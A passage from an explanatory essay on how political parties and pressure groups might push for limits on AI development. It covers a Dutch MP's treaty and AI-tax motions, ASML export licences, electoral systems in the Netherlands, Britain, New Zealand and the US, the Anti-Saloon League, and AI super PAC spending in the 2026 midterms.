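| A tax on companies that replace workers with AI | Small, through lower demand |
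| Public money for European AI and computing centres | Speeds it up |

The treaty is the most ambitious item, but the nuclear model has a weakness. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five that already had them kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. A close copy for AI could stop other countries from building the most powerful systems while American and Chinese companies continued. Dassen pairs the treaty with a ban, which could close this gap, but human dignity is a vague standard for deciding which systems are too powerful.

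A treaty also needs a way to catch cheats. Dassen wants the government to bring investors and scientists together with companies like ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to develop a mechanism that would reveal where and how customers use AI chips. The request makes sense for a Dutch politician, because few other countries have such a company. But ASML does not design the chips, so Nvidia and other designers, most of them American, would have to build in the checks.

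In the paper, Dassen also asks for a great deal of public support for AI. He wants the state to invest in European AI companies without requiring its money back, help pay for a European computing centre, and buy only European AI. He argues that a few American companies and their owners hold too much power over AI, and that Europe can't enforce its own rules while it depends on them.

He partly reconciles these aims by distinguishing general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which he thinks pose most of the risks, from specialised ones that find medicines or manage power grids, which bring most of the benefits. A government could limit the first kind and subsidise the second. But nine days before the paper, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) asked the government to take the lead in improving conditions for developing frontier models in Europe, including computing power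 and talent. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, which AI restraint is meant to limit.

Dassen could reply that Europe will have little say in a treaty if it has no advanced AI of its own, and that a European developer would be easier to control. Both points have some merit, but another well-funded competitor would also give existing developers a reason to hurry.

### What happened to his motions

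None of the twelve questions Dassen put to the government in the committee debate was about slowing AI down, and several were about catching up with other countries. The state secretary for economic affairs replied on 30 June in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026). She agreed that AI was urgent and listed investment plans, but rejected a special council of ministers on AI because a task force already covered it. She also saw no need for an emergency European summit.

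Dassen responded that evening with three motions in a debate on economic security. According to *Economische veiligheid en strategische autonomie*, the record of the debate in the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), he had missed the committee stage and could speak only because nobody objected. In one motion, he asked for investment in "physical AI", which controls machines in unpredictable surroundings, to help Dutch manufacturers who are short of workers.

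Dassen expressed more concern in the other two motions. He asked for an emergency summit in *Motie van het lid Dassen* (2026) and for a tax on AI in a second *Motie van het lid Dassen* (2026). Two days later he replaced the summit motion with *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (2026) and the tax motion with another *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (2026).

| Subject | Version of 30 June | Version of 2 July |
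|---|---|---|
| Summit | Press for an emergency summit of EU leaders this summer | Ask the European Council's president for an extra summit, with no deadline |
| AI tax | Propose one in the 2027 tax plan | Investigate how one could soften the shock of job losses |

Members often weaken a motion in this way to win over a minister or a larger party. The new versions contained little that the government would find difficult, and neither could bind it if passed. Even the original versions would not have limited how powerful AI systems may become. None of the three motions included the treaty, the ban or the chip checks from the previous week's paper.

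An earlier success shows how little a motion can achieve. In 2023 Dassen introduced a motion asking for a study of AI's effects at every ministry. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, called the idea too bureaucratic, but the House passed the motion anyway. Dassen complains that the government responded with a general letter about clear frameworks and close monitoring.

The request for frontier models won a government commitment. Aerdts wrote that the government would work with European partners to strengthen Europe's position in AI, and that this would carry out a motion by Klos, Dassen and two other members, apparently a later version of the one from 16 June. One of the other two, Martens-America, belongs to the VVD, a governing party. Dassen's calls for limits on AI have produced no comparable commitment.

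The votes on 2 July, the last before the summer recess, followed a similar pattern on other subjects. The Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden (stemmingen)* records decisions on four of Dassen's motions about Ukraine and defence. The House agreed to a study and to a request that a defence body be able to expand across Europe. It rejected his demands that the armed forces stop using software from the American company Palantir within two years and that the government inform parliament before taking further steps on a combat-aircraft programme. Four votes are a small sample, but the House seems more willing to support a study or European cooperation than to restrict ministers.

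That evening the Speaker also reported that members had tabled 3,733 motions since taking their seats the previous autumn. Because motions are easy to table, the government can easily neglect them.

In September the House held a follow-up to the June committee debate. The Tweede Kamer's *Innovatie* shows that the chair expected Dassen, but he was not in the room when the debate began and never spoke. He was his party's only member in the House, so it had nobody to send in his place. Other members tabled eight motions, mostly about money for innovation and fewer rules for business, and none about limiting AI.

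### Would other small parties do more?

The Party for the Animals already rejects economic growth as a goal, so it might seem a more natural ally than Volt. In the debate of 30 June, its speaker argued that people could live well with fewer things and more repairs. The party's three motions were about energy, raw materials and repair, but none mentioned AI.

The party's votes suggest it might support some limits on AI. It backed Dassen's motion on Palantir, as did the Socialist Party, PRO (the new party of Labour and GreenLeft) and the far-right Forum for Democracy. On the same evening, the three left-wing parties opposed a motion about paying for land reclamation to make room for industry, energy and AI infrastructure, while Volt supported it. They may have objected to something other than AI, since the motion's sponsors also had nuclear power in mind. Still, a campaigner who wants fewer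 data centres would probably find more sympathy in these three parties than in Volt.

Green parties don't have a common position on AI restraint. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, Greens among them, responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. They shared the letter's concern about the speed of development and called for a world summit on very powerful AI. They did not endorse the pause, but promised rules for the most capable models instead.

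Later that year Germany, France and Italy tried to keep binding rules for those models out of the Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Germany's economy ministry, then led by the Green politician Robert Habeck, argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. This is almost exactly the distinction between ordinary regulation and AI restraint. The final law did include binding duties, so the Greens in Brussels got more of what they wanted than Habeck did. A Green party may care about AI's risks and still prioritize its country's AI companies once in government.

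The Pirates worked on the AI Act too, but mainly to stop the police from using facial recognition in public places. In 2023 the Parliament voted to ban real-time use completely, though the final law allows exceptions, such as searches for missing people. The ban was a real achievement for a tiny group and its allies, but it restricts one use of AI rather than its development. The Pirates distrust state surveillance, so they could even oppose AI restraint if enforcing it meant monitoring who uses computer chips.

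### A new party or an existing one?

Campaigners who work with an existing party can use its seats in parliament immediately. Dassen needed no new votes to submit his paper or question ministers, whereas a new Dutch party would first have to win about 70,000. A party's only MP also has few staff and many subjects to cover, so outside experts who can draft a good motion may have more influence with that MP than with a party that has 25 MPs and its own researchers.

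Few voters think of Volt as the AI party, so members of larger parties could sign Dassen's motion on frontier models without strengthening a rival's reputation on the issue.

The disadvantage of working through an existing party is that it has its own priorities. Volt cares most about a stronger Europe, and in June 2026 that aim conflicted with AI restraint. If Volt joins a government, it may well give up the treaty to save the investment fund. Campaigners for AI restraint would have no way to punish it, since most of its voters chose it for other reasons. A party founded to slow AI could also compromise, but its members and voters would notice.

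Dutch voters have an option in between, because they vote for a named candidate on a party's list. A candidate who personally wins more than a quarter of the quota (about 17,620 votes in 2025) moves ahead of the party's own order, as long as the party has won enough seats. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a new AI-restraint party won 53,000 votes and no seat. A third of those voters could have elected a candidate from a larger party's list.

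The party would first have to accept the candidate, and could refuse anyone too awkward. In a party with only one seat, the candidate would also have to win more votes than the leader. Once elected, the new member would face pressure to vote with colleagues, although Dutch members who leave their party can keep their seats. For a movement that can mobilise 20,000 people but not 70,000, this is probably the best route into the Dutch parliament.

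A new party makes more sense if every existing party refuses to include AI restraint in its manifesto or to accept a candidate who supports it. Campaigners can test this with little effort before an election by proposing amendments at party conferences. A refusal would also help them explain to voters why the country needs another party.

### What could seats buy?

By either route, campaigners could influence the leading AI companies only through their own government. The Dutch government can influence them mainly through its votes on EU law, its export licences and its diplomacy. To get the government to use these powers, a small party needs something to offer in return.

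The Netherlands is a good place to bargain now because it has its first minority government. The three governing parties won 66 of the 150 seats in 2025, so they need at least ten votes from other members to pass a law or a budget. An AI-restraint party with two seats could offer its votes in return for a team of diplomats to work on a treaty, or for a legal limit on new data centres.

The government can usually find those ten votes without the party. PRO has 20 seats and could supply them all, so the party's two members matter only when the larger opposition parties refuse. They could then ask for something modest, as the Finnish Greens' experience with nuclear power suggests. A promise to start negotiations is also hard to enforce. If the minister makes no progress in three years, the party can withdraw its support but can't take back its votes on earlier budgets.

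**EU law.** The Dutch parliament also has some influence over how its government votes in Brussels. It can place a formal reservation on a European proposal, which obliges the minister to consult the House before agreeing to anything. The House did this with a package of tax laws on 2 July, without a debate or a counted vote. A small party could propose a reservation whenever EU governments wanted to weaken the AI Act.

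The Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population. Blocking most EU laws takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population between them, so a Dutch minister would need several allies, probably including a large country. The trend is against restraint, and Dassen notes that the EU agreed in May 2026 to delay some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by a year. Still, blocking a change that would weaken the Act is easier than passing a stricter law, which needs a majority of governments and of the European Parliament.

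Even a strict European law would mostly control what companies sell in Europe. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but the company could still train and sell it elsewhere. Losing a market of 450 million people would hurt the company and might persuade it to accept limits, but if its rivals faced no such order, it might leave the European market to them instead.

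In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them for all users, including Americans. The decision showed how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. Aerdts thought the effect on Dutch competitiveness was small because businesses still had good alternatives, some of them freely available. That is reassuring for anyone who fears that restraint would ruin the economy, but it also means that removing a single model does little to limit what people can do with AI.

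The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, including those used to train frontier models. Exporting the machines requires a Dutch licence, and the government has never allowed one to go to China. In 2023 it extended the licensing rules to some less advanced machines. A party in government could therefore influence the world's supply of AI chips through the ministry that issues these licences.

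The United States supports the existing controls because they target China. Slowing AI everywhere would mean refusing to sell machines to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the American government would almost certainly retaliate. It could do so easily, because ASML makes the machines' light source, an essential part, in California. A refusal would also affect far more than AI, because the machines print chips for phones and other products. The effect on AI development would take years to appear, because the machines chipmakers already own would keep working.

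ASML could also move some of its work abroad. In 2024, when ASML was considering expanding outside the Netherlands, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven, where the company is based. The government is unlikely to stop ASML from selling its main product after promising so much to keep it.

Conditions on licences are more realistic. The government could require buyers to help track AI chips, or to make only chips that contain the checks Dassen wants. In practice, it would still need American agreement. Companies might also challenge the conditions in court, since EU law allows national export controls for public security and human rights but has no provision on slowing AI. Germany has similar leverage, because ASML buys the mirrors for its best machines from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf. The two countries together would be harder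 to threaten than the Netherlands alone.

Small countries have started important treaties on technologies they did not possess. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, first proposed a ban on their spread at the United Nations in 1958. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It helped Ireland that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear powers. An AI treaty would also depend on what the two leading countries wanted, and many campaigners think ten years would be too long to wait.

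In 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on military AI, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a non-binding joint statement. A Dutch summit on AI restraint might also end without binding commitments, but it would bring together officials who rarely discuss the subject. A small party could reasonably ask for such a summit in exchange for its votes on a budget.

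A Dutch campaign against nuclear weapons shows that parliamentary pressure can bring a government into treaty talks without winning its support for the treaty. After more than 40,000 people signed a petition for a national ban, the lower house pressed the government in 2016 to join negotiations on a worldwide one. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks the following year. It cast the only vote against the resulting treaty, which 122 countries supported.

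## Why does first-past-the-post close off this route, and what do movements do instead?

A party with 8% of the vote, spread evenly across the country, would win 12 of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house but none of the 650 in the British House of Commons. At the 2024 British election, 8% of the vote was about 2.3 million votes, roughly ten times as many as the Dutch Party for the Animals received in 2025.

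Such a party would have averaged about 3,500 votes in each British constituency. The lowest winning share in any constituency that year was 26.7%, so the party would not have come close to winning a seat. If its supporters had instead been concentrated in constituencies in groups of 20,000, which is usually enough to win, they could have elected more than 100 MPs.

### Small parties lose twice

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger described two ways first-past-the-post holds small parties back. The mechanical effect is the loss of seats when officials count the votes. The psychological effect comes earlier, when voters who expect that loss decide not to waste their vote on a small party.

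Suppose a voter who wants AI slowed lives in a constituency where Labour is polling 38%, the Conservatives 36% and an AI-restraint party 8%. Her vote can affect the result only by helping to decide between Labour and the Conservatives, so if she slightly prefers Labour, she has good reason to vote Labour. If half of the small party's supporters reason this way, its vote falls to 4% and it looks even more hopeless at the next election. Donors, reporters and possible candidates can reason the same way and turn to the larger parties.

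Gary Cox extended this argument to districts of any size in *Making Votes Count* (1997). In a district with M seats, the real contest is for the last seat, between the candidate in place M and the one just behind. Supporters of anyone further back can have more effect on the result by switching to one of those two. A district should therefore sustain at most about M+1 serious candidates, which means two under first-past-the-post, where M is 1.

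The rule depends on voters knowing who is out of the running. If two challengers are tied for second place, their supporters don't know which one to abandon. If the winner is certain, supporters of a hopeless candidate gain nothing by switching. In districts with more than about five seats, few voters can tell who is competing for the last seat. For the Dutch lower house, the limit would be 151 parties, which is too high to have any practical effect.

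The rule also applies to each district separately. Different pairs of parties can compete in different places, which is how Canada and Britain have kept more than two parties in parliament. British voters now follow the rule only loosely, since a seat won with 26.7% of the vote must have had at least four candidates with substantial support. But even if voters stop worrying about wasting their votes, each seat still goes to the candidate with the most votes.

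### The same country under two systems

The Netherlands and Britain differ in many ways, so comparing them leaves room for other explanations. Comparisons within New Zealand and within Britain are better because each country changed its electoral rules.

| Election | Rules | Party | Vote share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1975 | First-past-the-post | Values | 5.2% | 0 of 87 |
| New Zealand, 1990 | First-past-the-post | Greens | 6.8% | 0 of 97 |
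| New Zealand, 1999 | Proportional | Greens | 5.2% | 7 of 120 |
| European Parliament, Britain, 1989 | First-past-the-post | Greens | 14.9% | 0 of 81 |
| European Parliament, Britain, 1999 | Proportional | Greens | 6.3% | 2 of 87 |

New Zealand's Values Party, founded in 1972, was one of the first green parties in the world. *New Zealand since 1963*, from the ICPP, an academic project on political parties, describes the Greens of 1990 as the same party under a new name. Electoral Commission results show that Values' share of the vote fell from 5.2% in 1975 to 2.4% in 1978 and 0.2% in 1981. In 1999 the Greens also won 5.2%, and Scoop's *Election Results Table* (1999) gives them one district seat and six from the party list. They have been in parliament ever since.

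The comparison probably understates the effect of the electoral rules. The people who voted for Values in 1975 did so even though they could expect it to win no seats, and others who liked the party must not have voted for it for that reason. Internal disputes also hurt Values, so the electoral system does not explain all of its decline.

Much larger parties did almost as badly. Social Credit, a monetary reform party, won 20.7% of the vote in 1981 but only two of 92 seats. The New Zealand Party won 12.3% in 1984 but no seats. Yet in 1990 NewLabour won a seat with 5.2%, fewer votes than the Greens, because its leader already represented a Christchurch district and kept his voters there.

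New Zealanders eventually replaced first-past-the-post. In both 1978 and 1981 the National Party had won more seats than Labour with fewer votes, which gave supporters of a large party a grievance too. Voters chose proportional representation in a 1993 referendum and first used it in 1996. Campaigners for AI restraint in Britain or Canada could join the movement for electoral reform, but New Zealand first used its new system 18 years after the 1978 election.

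The British Greens won no seats in the 1989 European election and two in 1999, even though their vote fell by almost three-quarters. Green History UK puts their 1989 total at 2,292,705, and Election Polling's *European Parliament Election 1999 Results* records 625,378 for 1999. In 1994, still under first-past-the-post, the Liberal Democrats won two seats with about as many votes as the Greens had in 1989, because many of their supporters lived in the South West of England.

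The 1999 system still made it hard for small parties to win seats in smaller districts. The Greens won their seats in London and the South East, which had the most seats to fill, and narrowly missed one in the South West at three elections in a row. *Green parties and elections to the European parliament* (Rudig, 2019) finds consistent British support for the Greens from 1989 on, but they did not enter the House of Commons until 2010.

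### How UKIP got its referendum

In January 2013 the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on leaving the European Union if his party won the next election. The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which existed to take Britain out of the EU, had never won a seat at a general election. In May 2015 it received 3.9 million votes (12.6%) and one seat. The Conservatives won a majority, held the referendum a year later, and Britain voted to leave.

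UKIP owed much of its credibility to proportional elections. In 1999, at the first European election held under proportional rules, it won three seats with 7% of the vote. Taggart (2004), in *The European Parliament Election in the United Kingdom*, called its result five years later the "most spectacular feature" of that year's European election. In 2014 it came first. These elections brought UKIP television coverage and money for staff, and people could vote for it in them without risk of putting Labour into government. Conservative politicians could see from each result how many voters they might lose.

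UKIP also took votes disproportionately from the Conservatives, who had failed to win a majority in 2010 and could fall short again if they lost a few thousand votes in each close constituency. Many Conservative members of parliament agreed with UKIP anyway. In October 2011, 81 of them defied Cameron to support a referendum. Two Conservative members defected to UKIP in 2014 and won their seats back as UKIP candidates.

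The demand for a referendum was easy to grant because Cameron could promise one without saying that Britain should leave, and both wings of his party could hope to win it. A promise to refuse licences to AI companies would offend someone immediately.

It is hard to say how much credit UKIP deserves for Cameron's promise. He made it before the party's best results and more than a year after the rebellion, so the threat from colleagues may have mattered as much as the threat from voters. The two threats reinforced each other, since the rebels and UKIP could each point to the other's strength. An AI-restraint party would need a similar faction inside a larger party. It would also have to manage without the European elections, which Britain stopped holding when it left the EU.

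### Ways around the barrier

The British Greens have learned to win under first-past-the-post by concentrating on a few places. In 2024 they won four seats with about 1.8 million votes, while the right-wing populist party Reform UK won five with 4.1 million. Two of the Green seats were in Brighton and Bristol, and two were in rural areas that had usually voted Conservative. The party had spent years winning council seats nearby. In February 2026 it gained a fifth seat at a by-election in Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester. By-elections suit small parties because activists from across the country can work in one constituency.

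An AI-restraint party might try this in a university city such as Cambridge. It would need perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 votes, compared with 70,000 for a Dutch seat, but they would all have to come from that one city and would be a third or more of the votes cast there. Few causes have that much support anywhere, and a party known only for AI would find it hard to win council seats first.

Scotland and Wales elect their parliaments by more proportional rules. In 2021 the Scottish Greens won eight of 129 seats with about 8% of the regional list vote, and two of their members became ministers soon afterwards. Wales adopted a fully proportional system for its 2026 election, with 16 districts of six seats each. By the threshold formula, a party needs 14.3% of a district's vote to be certain of a seat, so a party with 8% in every district would probably win none. Neither parliament could license AI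 companies, but both control planning law, which affects where companies can build data centres.

Some American elections use ranked voting. In Maine's congressional elections, a voter can rank an AI-restraint candidate first and a Democrat second, and the vote passes to the Democrat if the first choice is eliminated. This removes most of the fear of wasting a vote. But the district still has only one seat, so a candidate with 8% of first choices still loses. The party would mainly gain a more accurate count of its support. Cambridge, Massachusetts, elects its nine city councillors together on ranked ballots, and a candidate who reaches the quota of about 10% wins a seat.

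New York and Connecticut allow fusion voting, in which a small party can nominate a larger party's candidate. The candidate's name appears on the ballot under both parties, and officials add the two totals together. An AI-restraint party could nominate whichever candidate supported licensing, and afterwards point to the votes cast under its name. In a close race, those votes might decide the winner. In New York, the party would keep its place on the ballot only by winning at least 2% of the vote or 130,000 votes, whichever is more, at every election for governor or president.

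### A case for an American AI party

*The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for founding a party under these rules. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about advanced AI. Kuperman wants the party to get AI into national debates, make support for safety more respectable, and collect enough votes to bargain with, but does not expect it to win a major election soon.

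American history offers some support for this. Ross Perot, a billionaire, ran for president as an independent in 1992 and won almost 19% of the vote but no state. Kuperman credits Perot with moving deficit reduction and protectionism into mainstream politics, and cites Rapoport and Stone's book *Three's a Crowd*, which traces lasting changes in the Republican Party to its pursuit of Perot's voters. More recently, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. averaged around 5% in the 2024 polls, withdrew, endorsed Donald Trump and became health secretary, with power over the vaccine policies he had long attacked.

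Kuperman also estimates the price from what presidential campaigns spent between 2004 and 2024. The last column of this table is each campaign's cost per percentage point multiplied by five. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Candidate | Spending | Vote share | Cost per point | 5% at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase Oliver, 2024 | $0.5 million | 0.42% | $1.1 million | $6 million |
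| Jill Stein, 2024 | $2.2 million | 0.56% | $4.0 million | $20 million |
| Gary Johnson, 2016 | $13.3 million | 3.28% | $4.0 million | $20 million |
| Ralph Nader, 2004 | $4.5 million | 0.38% | $11.9 million | $60 million |
| Cornel West, 2024 | $1.3 million | 0.05% | $24.0 million | $120 million |

Kuperman estimates that winning 5% of the vote would cost about $90 million in a near-worst case, and argues that even a 10% chance of winning concessions from a major candidate could be worth billions in government money for AI safety. The sum is plausible, since AI political groups spent almost as much on the 2026 congressional elections. Founders could also stop before spending most of the money if they failed to collect enough signatures for the ballot, which would show them that the idea was not working.

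The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that a party can keep buying votes at the same rate. Kuperman suggests that at Oliver's rate $12 million could buy 10% of the national vote. But Oliver was the candidate of the Libertarian Party, which already had a name, regular voters and a place on most ballots, and many of his votes would have come without a campaign. No third-party candidate in the data passed 3.3%, so the data don't show what the next seven points would cost. According to the post, larger campaigns also pay more per point.

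The post's score was below zero when the first comments appeared. One commenter, Seth Herd, liked the idea of taking AI safety into politics, especially if job losses came before the most dangerous systems did. But Herd objected to the post's promise of a "reasonable" chance of success, arguing that the party was unlikely to get anyone into the Senate in time. Kuperman replied that Perot, Kennedy and the American Greens had all influenced policy without winning, and that the party shouldn't be judged by seats.

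The examples only partly support this reply. Perot also campaigned against the North American free-trade agreement, but Congress approved it a year after the election. He could pay for long television broadcasts and took part in the presidential debates, whereas later third-party candidates have had to reach 15% in the polls to be invited. Kennedy had one of the most famous surnames in American politics, and he obtained only an appointment, which a president can end at any time. Kuperman's example for the Greens is the Green New Deal, which Jill Stein proposed in 2012 and some Democrats later took up, but Congress never passed it.

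Herd's larger worry was that if one party adopted AI safety, the other would attack it, as happened with the environment. Kuperman answered that a party with moderate positions would reduce this risk of polarisation, and that support from one large party was better than neglect by both. This is reasonable for research funding, which a single Congress can approve, but less convincing for a treaty. The US Senate ratifies treaties by a two-thirds majority, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. AI restraint would need votes from both parties and would have to survive the next change of government.

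Another commenter doubted that anyone votes on AI alone, and said that if enough people did, politicians in existing parties would adopt the cause. Kuperman largely accepted the first point, and a later version of the proposal describes a centrist party that would spend 10% to 25% of its time on AI.

### Spoilers and signatures

A small party can also help elect the candidate its supporters like least. Ralph Nader, the Green candidate in 2000, drew mostly on Democrats. He won more than 97,000 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush beat the Democrat Al Gore by 537 votes and so became president. Nader won 2.7% of the national vote that year, but four years later, on Kuperman's figures, he and the new Green candidate together won less than 0.5%. Many of Nader's 2000 voters had evidently decided not to take the risk again.

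Kuperman proposes that the party endorse the friendlier candidate in close states, or withdraw altogether in return for concessions. The threat to stay in the race only works if the other side believes it. A Democrat who expects the AI party to withdraw has no need to offer anything. A party that refuses to withdraw can make its next threat believable, but only by helping to elect a president who will speed AI up, and its supporters may not think they can wait four years.

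The party could avoid this by running only where the result is not in doubt. California and New York are safe for Democrats in presidential elections, and California is home to most of the leading AI companies. A good result there would show support without changing who won, but for the same reason it would not threaten the major parties.

Getting on the ballot can be hard in the United States, where each state sets its own rules. In 2024 an independent presidential candidate needed about 219,000 signatures in California, 113,000 in Texas and 45,000 in New York, but only 275 in Tennessee. Campaigns collect many more than the minimum because rivals challenge signatures in court. A Dutch party can run nationwide with about 600 declarations. Getting on the ballot is nearly as easy in Britain, where a candidate needs ten signatures and a £500 deposit in each constituency, so signature requirements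 alone don't explain why small parties fail there.

### The party that lost and the league that won

American opponents of alcohol tried both approaches through two organisations with the same goal, which makes the comparison unusually direct. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, ran candidates against Republicans and Democrats but never won more than about 2% of the presidential vote.

The Prohibition Party decided one election. In 1884 its candidate won about 25,000 votes in New York, mostly from people who would otherwise have voted Republican. The Republicans lost the state by little more than 1,000 votes, and with it the presidency. In 1888 the Republican platform expressed sympathy for efforts to promote temperance but made no commitment to act.

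The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates. It asked politicians of both parties how they would vote on alcohol and told its supporters whom to choose. It ignored a candidate's other opinions, and even whether he drank. The League worked through Protestant churches, which supplied speakers, small regular donations and lists of voters.

Suppose 50,000 people vote in a district and the Republican leads by 25,500 to 24,500. A separate party with 1,000 supporters would come a distant third and win no seat. But if those supporters start out as Republican voters and 501 of them switch to the Democrat, the Democrat wins, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Under first-past-the-post, a small group of voters can therefore have more influence in a close race by moving between the two large parties than by forming its own.

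The League demonstrated this in 1905. After Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, weakened a bill that would have let neighbourhoods ban saloons, the League campaigned for his Democratic opponent, who won. Politicians elsewhere noticed Herrick's defeat, which could hardly be blamed on a bad year for Republicans because the others on the statewide ballot were elected.

The League moved from local bans to state laws and only later to the national constitution. In 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, short of the two-thirds it needed. After the 1916 elections, supporters had enough votes. Congress passed the amendment in December 1917 and the states ratified it in January 1919, 26 years after the League's founding.

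Other factors helped the League. The war with Germany discredited brewers, many of whom had German names, and a new income tax had made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol. The Prohibition Party had also kept the issue in public debate for decades. But Prohibition lasted less than 14 years. Congress banned even beer, which surprised many people who had supported the amendment, and the states repealed the amendment in 1933. A disciplined minority can win a law that most voters do not want to keep, so limits on AI won this way may not last.

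### Primaries and AI money

American parties are unusually open to this kind of pressure because voters choose their candidates in primary elections, often with low turnout. In 2018 fewer than 17,000 primary votes were enough for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to unseat a senior congressman in a safe Democratic seat in New York. In Britain local party members usually choose the candidate, so campaigners have to join a party or persuade its members.

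In 2026 two networks of super PACs tried to influence American candidates' positions on AI. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, explains that such groups can raise unlimited money as long as they don't give it directly to a campaign. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither campaigns for AI restraint. Public First asks for transparency and export controls on chips, and a company that develops frontier models is unlikely to fund a campaign to stop their development.

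*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats. More than a quarter of it went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where the two networks fought over Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, defeated him without clearly defeating his policy. Fortune (2026) concluded soon afterwards that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

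The networks' own records looked much better. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, as had everyone Public First backed except Bores, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that such figures can mislead. The largest cryptocurrency network, which used the same methods, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only ten of its 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners earns a group their goodwill without giving politicians a reason to fear it.

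By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge attributes to the public's growing dislike of AI. In the largest such effort, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

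Public First's results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, and $960,000 on the primary campaign of a Republican in Alabama who lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election had strongly pro-AI records. Nobody can tell whether AI contributed to their defeats without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Democrats were also gaining across the country, and voters had other complaints, including the cost of living.

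Voters gave a clearer answer when they could vote on AI directly. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on the same day. Where the law allows such votes, campaigners can win one without a party.

Super PACs copied the Anti-Saloon League's willingness to work with both parties, but they relied on money rather than a bloc of voters. Their advertisements can introduce a candidate or damage one without mentioning AI. The League could tell a politician roughly how many people in his district would change sides, and why. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was probably the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists for stronger AI rules. In a close North Carolina district, it spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. The Democrat won, but he was the incumbent in a very good year for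 his party and might have won without the group's help.
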